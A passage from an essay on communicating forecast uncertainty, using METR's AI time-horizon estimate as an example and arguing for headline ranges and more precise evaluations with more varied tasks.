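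The caveat therefore needs as much publicity as the number. A publisher can make it harder to remove by putting it in the headline. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR could have led with "between 5 and 66 hours" instead of "about 12 hours". Journalists might still report only one end of the range, but they would have to do so deliberately. Even if everyone reads the caveat, people will still overweight the signal, but they won't also overestimate its precision.

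### Making the signal more precise

The simplest alternative is to improve the forecast. If its precision rises from 1/8 to 1, the average squared miss falls from 1.33 to 0.68, even though everyone sees the forecast and overweights it. Limiting or blurring the poor forecast reduces the miss to 0.96 at best. Improving the forecast also requires no secrecy, so there is nothing to leak. Cornand and Heinemann proved that more precision always helps when an authority chooses the size of its audience well, so even their case for a limited audience does not justify making information less precise.

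Lakdawala, Seo and Shim object, in *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*, that clearer communication about future interest rates makes financial markets respond more strongly, and that this volatility can spread to the rest of the economy. Improving a poor forecast likewise increases the guests' shared error at first, so someone who cares mainly about swings in the average action has reason to want a large improvement or none.

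A large gain in precision would be expensive. If precision depended only on the number of independent test tasks, an eightfold gain would require eight times as many tasks. For METR, the most useful additions would be long tasks with reliable human timings, which cost the most to produce. More coding tasks would not correct a bias that all coding tasks share. Correcting it would require tasks from other kinds of work that people have to check by hand.
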